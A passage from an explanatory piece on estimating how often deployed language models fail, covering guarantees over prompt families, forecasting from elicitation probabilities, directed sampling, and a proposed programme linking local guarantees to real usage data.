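Guarantees would help much more if they covered whole families of prompts, including prompts nobody has sent yet. The uncovered-mass bound would then apply, with an allowance for any failures the guarantees permit inside the families. A service with a billion requests a day could check three billion in three days, and if all of them fell inside covered families, the uncovered share would be below one in a billion. But a computer would have to recognise which prompts belong to each family, and no formula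 can do this for prompts grouped by meaning. The best population guarantee Zhou and colleagues obtained also still allowed a failure rate of about 30%.

Local estimates could be useful sooner as inputs to forecasts. Jones and colleagues' line depends on the ten highest elicitation probabilities. Measuring a probability of one in a million by ordinary sampling takes millions of responses to a single prompt, so Dorman and colleagues suggest using directed sampling to measure the probabilities for a few prompts, then extrapolating to the many prompts in deployment. This would make the points on the line more accurate, but would not show whether the line continues beyond them.

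No published study appears to have combined local guarantees with real usage data for a language model. Zhao proposes a research programme to do so, which would estimate how often users bring each kind of task, measure how failures vary with the task's wording, and correct for the judge's errors and for dependence between turns. Zhao describes testing all these parts together as an open research task.
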